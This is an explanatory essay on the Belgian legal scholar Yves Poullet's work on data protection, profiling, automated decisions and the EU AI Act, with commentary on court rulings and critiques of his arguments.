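# Yves Poullet on data protection, digital ethics and European AI regulation

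## Poullet's career and idea of privacy

Yves Poullet is a Belgian legal scholar who has worked on computers and the law since the late 1970s, mostly on privacy and data protection and, more recently, on artificial intelligence. He holds degrees in law and philosophy. According to the University of Namur's profile *Yves Poullet*, he directed CRID, the university's research centre on information technology and law, from its creation in 1979 until August 2010. He then served as rector of the university until 2017, when he became professor emeritus and took an associate post at the Catholic University of Lille.

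He has also spent much of his career advising the bodies that make the rules. In 1998 he was the main author of a report for the European Commission on what "adequacy" should mean. EU law lets organisations send personal data to a country outside the Union without further safeguards only if that country protects the data adequately. Poullet later assessed individual countries for the Commission, including the United States, Switzerland, Australia and, in 2010, Japan. He also wrote reports for the Council of Europe in preparation for its recommendations on profiling. He sat for twelve years on Belgium's privacy commission, the predecessor of today's Belgian Data Protection Authority, though the university's profile doesn't give the dates. He helped draft EU directives and Belgian laws too, so he often comments on rules he helped to write.

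The profile seems to date from about 2021 and omits two later offices. One was a seat on the Belgian Data Protection Authority's Litigation Chamber, which decides complaints and can impose fines. Poullet was an external member in September 2024, according to the Authority's *Rapport du colloque « 5 ans de la Chambre Contentieuse »* (2024). The chamber was then about to lose its external members because a reform put a single director in charge from spring 2025. A publisher's note of April 2025 still lists the seat. But a fellow member's term ended in 2025, according to the privacy conference CPDP's page *Romain Robert*, and Poullet's almost certainly ended at the same time.

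Poullet's other office is on the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, which checks whether the international police organisation follows its own rules on personal data. INTERPOL's *About the CCF* lists him as data protection expert and rapporteur of the supervisory chamber, for a five-year term that began on 11 March 2022. He holds this seat as of December 2026. All the seats fall vacant on 11 March 2027, and INTERPOL (2026) did not include him among the candidates for the new term.

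### The legal background

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A name is personal data, and so is a phone's location or a shopping record if someone can trace it to a person. The data controller decides why and how to process the data, and the data subject is the person the data is about. The controller needs a legal ground for the processing, such as the person's consent or a statutory duty. It must also state a purpose, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct what it holds about them. An independent authority supervises compliance. Most of the rules set the terms on which data may circulate, and only a small part of the law concerns secrecy.

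Two European organisations make such law, and newcomers often confuse them. The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states, including several outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. It works mainly through non-binding recommendations and treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, and people can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights for violating it.

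The European Union's 27 members have given it the power to legislate for them. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a Belgian can rely on it in a Belgian court without any further statute, but each state must first turn a directive into national law. The EU had an economic reason to legislate on data, because differing national rules would have hampered trade within the single market.

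The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is one of three instruments that recur throughout Poullet's later work. It replaced a 1995 directive, has applied since May 2018, and covers companies and most public bodies. Special rules apply to some uses of profiling, which is the automated processing of data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as creditworthiness or health. Before starting a high-risk operation, the controller must study the dangers in a data protection impact assessment.

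Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, as modernised in 2018. It covers many of the same subjects as the GDPR, but it requires states to write its rules into their own law, and countries outside Europe can join.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems whether or not they process personal data. Its method comes from product safety law. It bans a few practices outright and permits high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring, policing or credit scoring, only under specific duties. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must check, usually internally, that the system meets the Act's requirements, which is called a conformity assessment. Lighter duties fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. A bank that buys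 software to score loan applicants is therefore a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act, with different duties under each.

### The census judgment

Poullet's fullest statement of the purpose of data protection law predates both the GDPR and the AI Act. He wrote it with Antoinette Rouvroy, then a researcher at CRID. *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (Rouvroy and Poullet, 2009) starts from a December 1983 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The German parliament had unanimously passed a national census law, several associations challenged it, and the Court struck down some of its provisions. Rouvroy and Poullet thought that the Court's reasoning had become more useful as sensors, data mining and online tracking spread.

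The Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets individuals decide for themselves when, and within what limits, others learn facts about their lives. It derived the right directly from two articles of the constitution, one on human dignity and one on the free development of personality, rather than relying on Germany's existing data protection statute. The state may override the right for a predominant public interest if no less intrusive means would do and the law is clear about what it permits.

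In 1983, the Court was worried about computers. Officials no longer had to search card files by hand. They could store statements about a person without practical limit, retrieve them in seconds from anywhere, and combine separate collections into a nearly complete profile, which the person had no good way to check.

The Court then argued that people change their behaviour when they cannot tell who knows what about them. Those who suspect that someone is keeping a permanent record of unusual behaviour will try not to stand out. Those who expect the authorities to register them at a meeting, and fear trouble from it later, may stay at home. The uncertainty is enough to cause this, even if nobody misuses or reads the records. Rouvroy and Poullet accept this account without offering measurements of the effect. How much people change their conduct under observation is an empirical question that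 a constitutional judgment cannot settle, though the direction of the effect seems hard to doubt.

A person who stays away from a meeting loses a chance to develop opinions and test them against those of others. Other citizens lose too, because a democracy depends on people who are willing to speak and act together. The Court called self-determination "an elementary functional condition" of a free democratic society. Rouvroy and Poullet divide it into the ability to resist pressure to conform when forming one's own views and the ability to take part in public deliberation. They draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for the idea that private and public autonomy arise together, so neither is secure without the other.

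### Privacy as a means

If this is right, privacy is valuable mainly for what it makes possible. Rouvroy and Poullet call both privacy and data protection "intermediate" values that serve the final values of dignity and autonomy. They are careful about how far law can deliver autonomy. No state can make a person autonomous, any more than it can make a person happy. Leaving people alone is not enough either, since a four-year-old without any supervision is free from interference but has very little autonomy. The law can, however, protect some of the conditions under which people become capable of running their own lives.

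Those conditions include more than being left alone. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had failed in its duty under Article 8 by not telling families near a polluting plant about the risks. Rouvroy and Poullet use the case to show that the right to private life can require that people be given information, because nobody can choose sensibly where to live without knowing such risks.

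If privacy is treated as a means, the rules must change when the threats do. Rouvroy and Poullet contrast the German approach with the American test of whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Expectations fall as surveillance spreads, so under that test protection shrinks when people need it most. Warning people about surveillance does not solve the problem. Employees who know that their employer measures their output minute by minute no longer expect privacy, but they have still lost something. The weakness of the German approach is that it gives judges and legislators a purpose but leaves them to work out the rules. Rouvroy and Poullet concede that the content of privacy is indeterminate, and they think this is unavoidable.

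Rouvroy and Poullet also criticize EU law for separating data protection from privacy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. They grant that the separate article gives data protection more weight against competing laws, but they fear that lawyers will come to treat data protection as an end in itself and forget the dignity and autonomy behind it. Lawyers would then lose the standard for judging whether the rules still work.

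### Why data are not property

Rouvroy and Poullet reject the idea that "informational self-determination" means people own the data about them and so have the sole right to decide what happens to it. They argue that a self does not consist of data about it, and that information does not already exist inside a person but is produced, often in an exchange between several people. The doctor who compiles a medical file has some claim to it, as does the patient. They cite a similar puzzle from the legal scholars Jerry Kang and Benedikt Buchner about whether the fact that a customer bought a herbal remedy belongs to the customer or the shop.

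The more important reason follows from the argument about democracy. If privacy sustains a free society, it is not wholly the individual's to sell. For the same reason, Rouvroy and Poullet doubt that consent alone is enough to justify processing personal data. Websites obtain consent as a routine step in a transaction, sometimes in return for a discount or a lottery ticket, and users rarely know where the data will go next. They point out that under the 1995 directive, processing could be unlawful even with unambiguous consent if it was disproportionate to its purpose. Under the GDPR, which kept this structure, consent is one of six legal grounds, and the duties of fairness and data minimisation apply whichever ground the controller chooses.

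One objection is that Rouvroy and Poullet's theory begins with self-determination but ends by telling adults that they may not do as they like with information about themselves. On this view, nobody knows better than the shopper whether a discount is worth a record of their shopping, and a state that overrules them for their own good disrespects the autonomy it set out to protect. Rouvroy and Poullet cannot easily dismiss this objection, because they themselves say that interfering with a capable person's free and informed choice for that person's own good is unacceptable paternalism.

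Their best reply is that one person's disclosure affects other people, whether or not it harms the seller. Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who accept a tracking device (the mechanism is theirs, but the example is not). The careful drivers sign up first. After a while the insurer can treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving, and drivers who want to keep their journeys private have to pay more because others accepted the device. Limits on such bargains protect third parties, as limits on pollution do, and pollution limits are not usually considered paternalistic.

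This argument seems right, within limits. It justifies restrictions where disclosure by some people puts pressure on others, which covers much of the trade in profiles. It is weaker for an isolated bargain that does not affect anyone else. There, only the person's ignorance or weak bargaining position could justify overriding consent, and better information or stronger consumer rights might be enough to address these problems, as Rouvroy and Poullet partly accept.

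The right to informational self-determination has spread beyond Germany. The European Court of Human Rights and two human rights bodies in the Americas have since recognised it in some form, according to the international law blog EJIL: Talk!'s *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*.

### Individual, collective and societal risks

If privacy serves both the person and the political community, misusing data can harm both. Poullet's later work on AI makes this explicit. In *La dignité humaine à l'heure de l'IA et des neurosciences*, a short book on human dignity, Poullet (2025) treats threats to individual freedoms as only part of the problem, alongside threats to groups, democracy and the environment.

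Individual risks are risks to a particular person's freedoms. Rouvroy and Poullet mention a Microsoft patent application for a system that would let employers track each worker's heart rate, blood pressure and facial expression throughout the day. Workers monitored this way would find it hard to keep even annoyance private.

Collective risks fall on groups, typically through discrimination. An employer with access to data on trade-union membership, for example, can reject every applicant who belongs to a union. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so only someone who can compare the cases can detect the pattern.

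Societal risks concern what people hold in common, such as democracy, the rule of law or the environment. In the standard example, from the census judgment, people avoid demonstrations because they expect the police to keep a list of those who attend. If enough people do this, public opposition weakens, which affects even citizens who never meant to demonstrate and whose data no one has collected.

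## Profiling and machine learning under data protection law

Profiling can harm individuals, groups and society at once. Poullet has worked on rules for it since 2008, beginning with the Council of Europe's recommendations, and in 2020 he applied many of the same ideas to the GDPR.

### The 2010 recommendation

Five experts, including Poullet and Rouvroy, wrote *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism* (Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues, 2008) for the committee that oversees the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The law firm Hunton, in *Council of Europe Issues Recommendation on the Protection of Individuals*, traces the Council's 2010 recommendation to an expert report for this committee, almost certainly this one. Poullet also worked on the recommendation itself, according to the University of Namur, though officials from justice ministries and data protection authorities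 took part in the discussions too.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)13* on 23 November 2010. The recommendation separates the making of a profile from its use. A profile is a set of data that describes a category of people, such as likely tax evaders, and profiling means applying it to a particular person. Because the two steps are separate, outsiders can examine the criteria before anyone is harmed, and may notice that most of the "likely evaders" live in one poor district. Under the recommendation, online services should also let people read about what they offer without being profiled, unless those people consent.

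Poullet later called this an avant-garde text and credited it with the GDPR's rule that controllers must tell people about the "logic" of automated decisions. That gives the text, which he helped to write, slightly too much credit, because the EU's 1995 directive already gave people a right to know the logic of such decisions about them.

In its *ENDitorial* of June 2010, European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, criticised the latest draft of the text, which let states profile people and, when "necessary", ignore most of the rules on lawfulness, information and individual rights. The final version kept a similar exemption, provided that national law allowed it, for purposes such as state security and crime prevention, where a wrong profile can do the most damage.

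### Machine learning and the 2021 recommendation

By the end of the decade, the committee wanted to update the text. Poullet and the computer scientist Benoît Frénay presented a first report in 2019, and Poullet was rapporteur when the committee discussed the new recommendation. The final version of their report, the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), gives their own opinions. Frénay wrote the technical half and Poullet the legal half.

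Frénay explains machine learning with the example of an estate agency that wants to predict house prices. The agency has records of past sales, including features of each house such as floor area, number of bedrooms and age. It writes a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training means searching for the weights that bring the formula's results closest to the prices buyers paid. The agency can then use the formula, called a model, to predict the prices of unsold houses. Profiling applies the same method to people and usually predicts a category, such as customers who are about to leave for a competitor.

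Anyone can read the weights in a formula like this, but Google's image-recognition network Inception-v3 has almost 24 million of them. The computer performs every calculation exactly, and engineers can list them all, but no human can use that list to explain why the network produced a particular result.

Older profiling software, known as expert systems, applied rules that specialists had written. A learning system looks for correlations, and its users may not know beforehand which data will prove useful. Poullet imagines a tax office whose computer flags certain company managers as probable fraudsters because they own a red car, take package holidays on the Mediterranean and have a child and a dog. Data protection law requires the tax office to collect only the data it needs, but the office could not have known in advance that it would need data about dog ownership.

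Responsibility is also harder to assign. In 2017, Stanford researchers took Inception-v3, which Google had trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it on 129,450 pictures of skin lesions. A bias in such a system can come from either set of pictures, and a hospital that used the system would have assembled neither set.

Frénay and Poullet wanted everyone in an algorithm's supply chain to have duties. They wanted a company that sells an algorithm to document it, state what buyers must not use it for, and help with testing. Poullet made an exception for people who give software away, because heavy duties would discourage them from publishing it.

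The ministers adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* on 3 November 2021. It takes over the report's definition of a model almost word for word but changes the duty to document. Point 3.12 puts the burden on the buyer. A controller, or a processor handling data on its behalf, that acquires data or algorithms from someone else should obtain the documents it needs to check their quality and their relevance to its purpose. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model should therefore ask how the seller trained it, but the point gives the bank no way to compel a seller who refuses, so it can only buy elsewhere. Large buyers may get their documents by using that option, but a small employer probably won't.

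More of the report's proposals on explanations were kept. People can ask about their own data, the anonymised data behind a profile and, if the system uses machine learning, the model. Trade secrets must not prevent them from understanding a decision. They can also challenge the profiling before someone with the authority and knowledge to change the result.

On collective harm, the ministers went further than Poullet had thought possible under existing powers. He thought data protection authorities could investigate and criticise practices that harm groups or democracy, but perhaps could not punish them until legislators extended the authorities' remit. The ministers recommended that authorities take such risks into account in their decisions, accept complaints from associations, and impose sanctions where appropriate. They only partly adopted his proposal for a multidisciplinary AI authority.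 They did not ask states to create one, but they asked data protection authorities to coordinate with such a body where one exists. They also recommended that the "competent authority" assess the risks of AI systems that public bodies use for profiling.

The most important proposal the ministers dropped was Poullet's call for collective bargaining, in which consumer groups would negotiate the terms of large-scale profiling with the companies that carry it out. The ministers kept individual consent as one of several legal grounds, with stricter conditions, and reduced the role of representatives to consultation during risk assessments. States are also free to ignore the whole recommendation, so the GDPR's requirements matter more for most Europeans.

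### Data and companies that the GDPR misses

Poullet's book *Le RGPD face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The GDPR facing the challenges of artificial intelligence") was published in 2020. Ljupcho Grozdanovski (2022), a legal scholar at Liège, reviewed it in the *Common Market Law Review*. According to Grozdanovski, Poullet's general view is that the GDPR covers too narrow a range of data and too few of the people and companies that handle it.

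The GDPR covers only personal data, while most profiling mixes personal data with anonymous data. A police force may combine a suspect's record with crime statistics for the suspect's neighbourhood. If it discloses only the record, the suspect will not understand why the computer picked them out. Poullet also made this argument in the report, adding the example of a supermarket that tracks a shopper through a radio tag. The shop doesn't know the shopper's name, but it can follow them and send them an advertisement for whatever is on the nearest shelf.

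Anonymous data are hard to bring under the GDPR because its rights belong to the person whom the data concern, and nobody in particular could demand access to a table of burglaries or ask the police to erase it. The gap in protection is also smaller than it looks. A risk score attached to a named suspect is personal data, whatever went into it, and the GDPR's preamble mentions "singling out" as a means of identifying someone, which probably covers the shopper. But Poullet's argument still works in a narrower form. When anonymous data help to produce a judgment about a person, that person should learn about those data. This needs only a fuller duty of explanation, like the one in the 2021 recommendation.

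Groups are harder to protect than individuals. Suppose an employer's software gives a lower score to every applicant from a district with widespread illiteracy. Each applicant can ask for their own data, but the district has no rights under the GDPR, and a resident who never applied for a job has no data to request. Better explanations to individuals would not solve this, so an association or an authority has to be able to examine the system as a whole.

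Poullet objects that the GDPR places its duties on controllers and processors and leaves out many of those who supply the data or design the algorithm. Courts have narrowed this gap a little by treating several organisations as joint controllers. Poullet cites the EU Court of Justice's 2018 judgment on Facebook fan pages but gets the facts wrong. He describes a singer's fan club that paid Facebook for data about its readers, whereas the case concerned a German education company that received visitor statistics free of charge. The Court held that the company shared responsibility with Facebook because it had helped decide how Facebook would process data about the page's visitors.

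Joint control does not cover a firm that sells a finished model and never handles the buyer's data. Poullet seems right that data protection law does not extend far enough in this case. The AI Act later took a different approach by imposing duties on providers.

### Consent and its alternatives

Grozdanovski reports that Poullet would no longer require consent for automated data processing, because people who accept cookies seldom know what they are agreeing to. Poullet would rely instead on collective negotiation and on better use of two existing principles. Data minimisation limits a controller to the data it needs, and proportionality requires that processing not be excessive for its purpose.

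This makes the proposal sound more radical than it is, since the GDPR does not generally require consent for automated processing. It also simplifies Poullet's position. In *IA, Erreur et Droit*, a paper for a September 2020 conference in Lille, Poullet (2020) called individual consent "un leurre" (an illusion) if the user has no choice between different kinds of processing. A search engine's operator knows far more than the user, who needs the service now and can't bargain over it. He wrote that only control by an authority or by users collectively could make such processing legitimate. His view comes close to Grozdanovski's version.

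He and Frénay take a more moderate position in the report they completed the following month. They accept that consent can be valid, though it seldom meets the legal conditions, and a company that obtains it must still satisfy the other rules. For profiling that reveals sensitive facts, Poullet insists on explicit consent and an alternative without profiling. One of his examples is a music service that takes a listener's African background into account when it recommends songs. He does not rule out paying people to accept profiling, but says it depends on the sum, the data, the purpose and, above all, negotiation with the authorities and consumer representatives.

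Collective negotiation has advantages over asking each user to click "I agree". A consumer association can hire someone to read the terms, and a company can't dismiss it as easily as a single customer. It also suits profiling, because an individual cannot consent on behalf of the other people affected. When one person joins a social network, their friends feel pressure to join, and the data of millions of users shape the model used to assess each of them.

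However, Frénay and Poullet do not settle who would choose the associations, whether a user could reject the terms the associations agreed to, or what would happen if the talks failed. A consumer group facing a dominant search engine has no threat comparable to a trade union's strike unless the law gives it one, for example by banning the profiling until the parties agree.

Minimisation is a less promising substitute than the review suggests. In the Lille paper, Poullet says that it is hard to apply to machine learning because these systems need varied data to find unexpected correlations. As a compromise, he proposes that developers exclude data that are unrelated to the purpose and that people would not expect them to use, and that they test early results for absurd correlations. Part of this idea appears in the 2021 recommendation, under which controllers should use only categories of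 data that people can reasonably expect.

That test is hard to reconcile with Poullet's earlier work. He and Rouvroy had rejected the American reliance on reasonable expectations because expectations fall as surveillance spreads. The same could happen here, because once every insurer uses shopping records, customers will expect it and the test will allow it. Requiring a connection with the purpose is safer, provided that a statistical correlation alone doesn't count as a connection, since that would make the dog relevant to tax fraud.

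### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

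Grozdanovski notes that the book raises the standard open questions about this article, including what counts as an automated decision, when it affects someone significantly and how much explanation must accompany it. Poullet's report offers a test for the first question when discussing the similar rule in Convention 108+. If a bank employee approves a computer's suggestion, for example, Poullet would ask whether the employee has the time and competence to depart from such suggestions, and whether they ever do. Actual practice matters because an employee who overrules the machine and is wrong will have to justify it, while one who follows the machine is rarely blamed.

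Poullet objects to the GDPR's use of the phrase "the logic involved" for explanations, because a learning system has only correlations, unlike an expert system, which follows rules people wrote. He thinks people should be told which data went into the result, where the data came from, roughly how much each type counted, and how the system combined them. Public bodies would have to explain more, except where this would help fraudsters. The Council of Europe recommendation gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of any decision or draft decision based on profiling, so the right applies even if a human makes the final decision.

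The EU Court of Justice has since answered some of these questions. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

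The judgment prevents companies from escaping Article 22 by splitting a decision between them, which addresses part of Poullet's complaint about the chain of suppliers. It leaves open how strongly a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A national court deciding this could reasonably use his questions about time, competence and actual practice.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check found that the customer might not pay. The Court held that such a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed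 the result. The lawyer Étienne Wery (2025) wrote in *Décision automatisée*, on the day of the judgment, that people can check an automated decision only if they can understand the logic behind it.

The Court's suggestion has the technical advantage of working even if nobody can interpret a network with 24 million weights. The operator can change one fact about the customer, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This gives the customer something specific to dispute, though it does not show that the criteria are fair.

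Companies can no longer withhold an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. They must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Poullet had wanted to allow secrecy only where strictly necessary, so the Court's solution is somewhat more favourable to companies. The Court also referred to how the controller used the customer's personal data, which leaves it unclear whether the explanation must cover anonymous data, one of Poullet's main concerns.

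### Grozdanovski's criticisms

Grozdanovski recommends the book highly but finds its account of AI too thin. The book says little about how hard AI is to define, or about how developers label data and then test and validate a system, which weakens its explanation of why learning systems are opaque and sometimes harmful. The criticism doesn't apply to the Council of Europe report, where Poullet's co-author Frénay, who builds machine learning systems, supplies much of this material.

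Grozdanovski also wanted Poullet's view on technical standards. Expert bodies had begun to turn principles such as human oversight into checklists and technical requirements, and Grozdanovski doubted that a system that met them would always give people the protection the GDPR intends. An engineer might satisfy an oversight standard by adding a stop button, which would not help a rejected applicant who wants someone to reconsider the case. The expert principles dated from 2019, but part of this criticism is unfair because Grozdanovski asked how the GDPR's right to human intervention relates to an article of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed only after the book came out.

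Poullet's most practical omission is that he doesn't say which law a victim of algorithmic discrimination should use in court. Grozdanovski imagines such a victim and asks whether they should sue under the GDPR, the future AI Act, the EU's equality directives or all three. Poullet comes closest to an answer in the report, but there he only suggests who could sue for the members of a group, namely associations or even public prosecutors.

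In many cases, a rejected job applicant would probably do best to combine the GDPR with the equality directives. The GDPR helps the applicant find out how the employer's system reached its result. The equality directives offer a stronger claim, because once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. However, the directives protect only certain characteristics, such as ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability and age. An applicant whom the software rejected because of where they live would have to show that the district was a proxy for one of these.

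## The EU AI Act and the assessment of risk

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act, which aimed to regulate companies that sell finished models. Poullet welcomed the proposal that autumn in *Vers un droit européen de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), mainly because he supported the policy behind it.

### The "third way"

The Commission wanted Europe to develop AI differently from both the United States and China. As Poullet describes it, American policy relies on the market and tries to preserve the country's lead, while the Chinese state uses AI for economic growth, social control and its own security. He admits that this is close to caricature. The European "third way" combines "excellence", meaning well-funded research, with "trust", meaning rules that protect people. The Commission reasoned that people resist systems they distrust, so strict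 rules should help the industry in the long run. Poullet (2022), in *Vers un droit européen de la société du numérique*, adds that the EU had lost faith in self-regulation and now preferred a binding framework that left companies some room within it.

Europe invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. No European company has as much data as Google or Alibaba, so the Commission wanted businesses, public bodies and citizens to pool their data.

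Poullet concluded that the European bet was far from won but worth making. He gave no evidence that trust leads people to use more AI, and the results so far are not encouraging. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, find that the EU underperforms in AI investment and innovation. They fear that its many digital laws together burden small European firms the most. But the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can hardly have caused this underperformance, because they do not apply yet.

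Poullet also criticised specific parts of the draft, and the legislators dealt with several of his complaints. The draft banned systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and he asked why it protected only these groups. The final Act also protects people in a vulnerable social or economic situation and covers other kinds of significant harm. The draft banned social scoring only by public authorities, whereas the final ban includes companies. He also wondered whether a supermarket could use live facial recognition in its car park. The final ban on live facial recognition covers only law enforcement, so the supermarket would have to follow the rules for high-risk systems and the GDPR's strict limits on biometric data.

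Another complaint was that the list of high-risk systems mixes types of data, sectors and purposes. Under the draft, a simple program that applied an exam board's own rules would have been high-risk, while software that monitors farmers using aerial images would not. The final Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the exam board's program probably falls outside the Act.

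### Public authorities

In *Intelligence artificielle et services publics* (2022), Poullet and the Namur researcher Noémi Bontridder examine the role of public authorities in the third way. Authorities are supposed to give companies access to taxpayer-funded data and receive data in return, such as journey records from Waze or Uber that could help them plan transport. They are also supposed to use AI themselves, partly to set an example.

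Poullet and Bontridder dispute that a computer allocating social housing or student grants is more objective than an official, though it may appear so. They argue that data leave out context, such as a job applicant's recent bereavement, and that officials may hide behind the machine. They wanted public bodies to publish their algorithms and explain the legal and factual reasons for each decision. The draft Act only required the provider to make the system understandable to the authority using it, which does not help the person whose grant the authority refuses.

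They also saw that an authority might count as a provider. Authorities seldom write their own software, but they often commission it to detailed specifications. If a city then puts the system into service under its own name, it may have to meet all the provider's obligations and need a new team of experts. The final definition does not solve this problem. A city that buys a standard product is only a deployer, unless it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially.

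### Two kinds of assessment

In *The data protection impact assessment or rather the privacy impact assessment*, Poullet (2023) compares the GDPR's main method of prevention with the AI Act's. He worked from the 2021 draft and thought later amendments did not matter much for his purposes. He was wrong, because legislators went on to add several of the safeguards he found missing.

Data protection authorities have published nine warning signs of high-risk processing, and processing that shows at least two of them usually requires a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. In it, the controller describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the authority before the processing starts. Poullet notes that this procedure is weak because the controller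 itself decides whether a high risk remains.

The AI Act uses a closed list to define high-risk systems instead of an open test. The provider of a listed system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and make sure that the system records events and that people can oversee it. After completing the conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

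Poullet finds the AI Act's procedure much more detailed than the GDPR's but its substance vaguer. The GDPR has well-developed principles about what a controller may do with data, while the draft Act named many values without explaining what they require. This seems right, and it supports Grozdanovski's doubts about technical standards. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official European standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

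He is less reliable on which risks each assessment covers. In the 2023 chapter he doubts that the GDPR's assessment includes discrimination, because an amendment to add it failed. Yet a year earlier he and Bontridder had written that the assessment should consider discrimination against groups. Their earlier view is better, because the GDPR refers to rights and freedoms in general and its preamble mentions discrimination.

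His view of the AI Act changed as well. In 2021 he complained that the draft paid too little attention to collective and societal risks, but in 2023 he praised it for including them. His evidence was the Commission's explanatory memorandum, which mentions concerns ranging from human dignity to the environment but is not binding. His earlier judgment was more accurate, because the final Act's duty to manage risks covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaves environmental impact mostly to voluntary codes.

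The chapter is also inconsistent about certification. Poullet first says, correctly, that most providers assess their own systems, but later he describes certification by "notification authorities" as mandatory for high-risk systems. In fact, independent testing organisations called notified bodies do the certifying, and the authorities approve those bodies. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already required outside testing.

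Certification under the GDPR is voluntary and covers only data protection. A CE mark therefore does not prove that a company uses an AI system lawfully under the GDPR. The final Act requires the provider to declare that a system that processes personal data complies with the GDPR, but this is still the provider's own statement.

### The profiling firm and the retailers

Poullet imagines a firm that develops a system for profiling consumers and supplies it to several retailers. Under the AI Act, the firm is the provider and each retailer is a deployer. Under the GDPR, the firm is a controller only for the personal data it uses in development and testing, while each retailer is the controller of its own customers' data. The retailer probably processes far more data than the firm and has heavier duties under the GDPR, but its duties under the AI Act are lighter.

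Poullet adds in a note that the latest version of the Act had replaced "provider" with "operator". But the Act kept "provider", as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. The draft's "user" became "deployer", and "operator" is a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.

Poullet does not ask whether the system is high-risk. If it only chooses advertisements, it is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and neither company has to assess it under the Act. If it also judges whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it is high-risk, and both companies have further obligations.

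| | Profiling firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Role under the GDPR | Controller of its test data | Controller of its customers' data |
| Role under the AI Act | Provider | Deployer |
| System only chooses advertisements | Data protection impact assessment if its testing is high-risk | Data protection impact assessment if its use is high-risk |
| System also judges creditworthiness | Conformity assessment as well | Fundamental rights impact assessment as well |

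Neither company can judge the risks alone. The firm knows how it trained the model, and the retailer knows what happens to customers who get a low score. The Act therefore requires the firm to supply instructions and information about the system, which the retailer must use in its data protection impact assessment.

Poullet and Bontridder regretted that the draft had no category for those who supply only a component, such as a dataset or an algorithm. The final Act requires such suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. It exempts most free and open-source components, much as Poullet had proposed for profiling software. Unlike the draft, it also contains rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must give documentation to companies that build on them.

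### The insurer

Poullet's other example is an insurer that uses AI to match each customer's life or car insurance premium as closely as possible to that customer's own risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 drivers each pay €500 a year, or €50,000 in total. The insurer uses the software to identify 80 careful drivers and cuts their premiums to €400 each. They now pay €32,000 in total, so the other 20 must each pay €900, which is €400 more than before, to keep the insurer's income the same.

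Poullet says a data protection authority might approve the system if every driver gave informed consent. An equality body might still call it discriminatory, because it makes insurance disproportionately expensive for some people and undermines the pooling of risks.

The example shows why one authority's approval may not settle the matter, but it combines two objections, discrimination and the loss of risk pooling. Charging risky drivers more is not in itself discrimination in the legal sense, but it may become so if the 20 drivers belong disproportionately to a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, and the insurer cannot justify the difference. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled against different premiums for men and women, even though sex predicts accidents fairly well. The loss of pooling would remain a problem even if the 20 drivers had nothing in common except bad luck. How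 far careful drivers should subsidise risky ones is a political question, which an insurer's impact assessment is poorly suited to answer.

Under the final Act, AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance is high-risk, but AI that prices car insurance is not.

### Safeguards against lenient self-assessment

Poullet's main worry about both laws is that companies assess themselves, so they may deny that their system is high-risk or treat the assessment as a form to fill in. The final Act allows some such denials. A provider may declare that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example if the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people.

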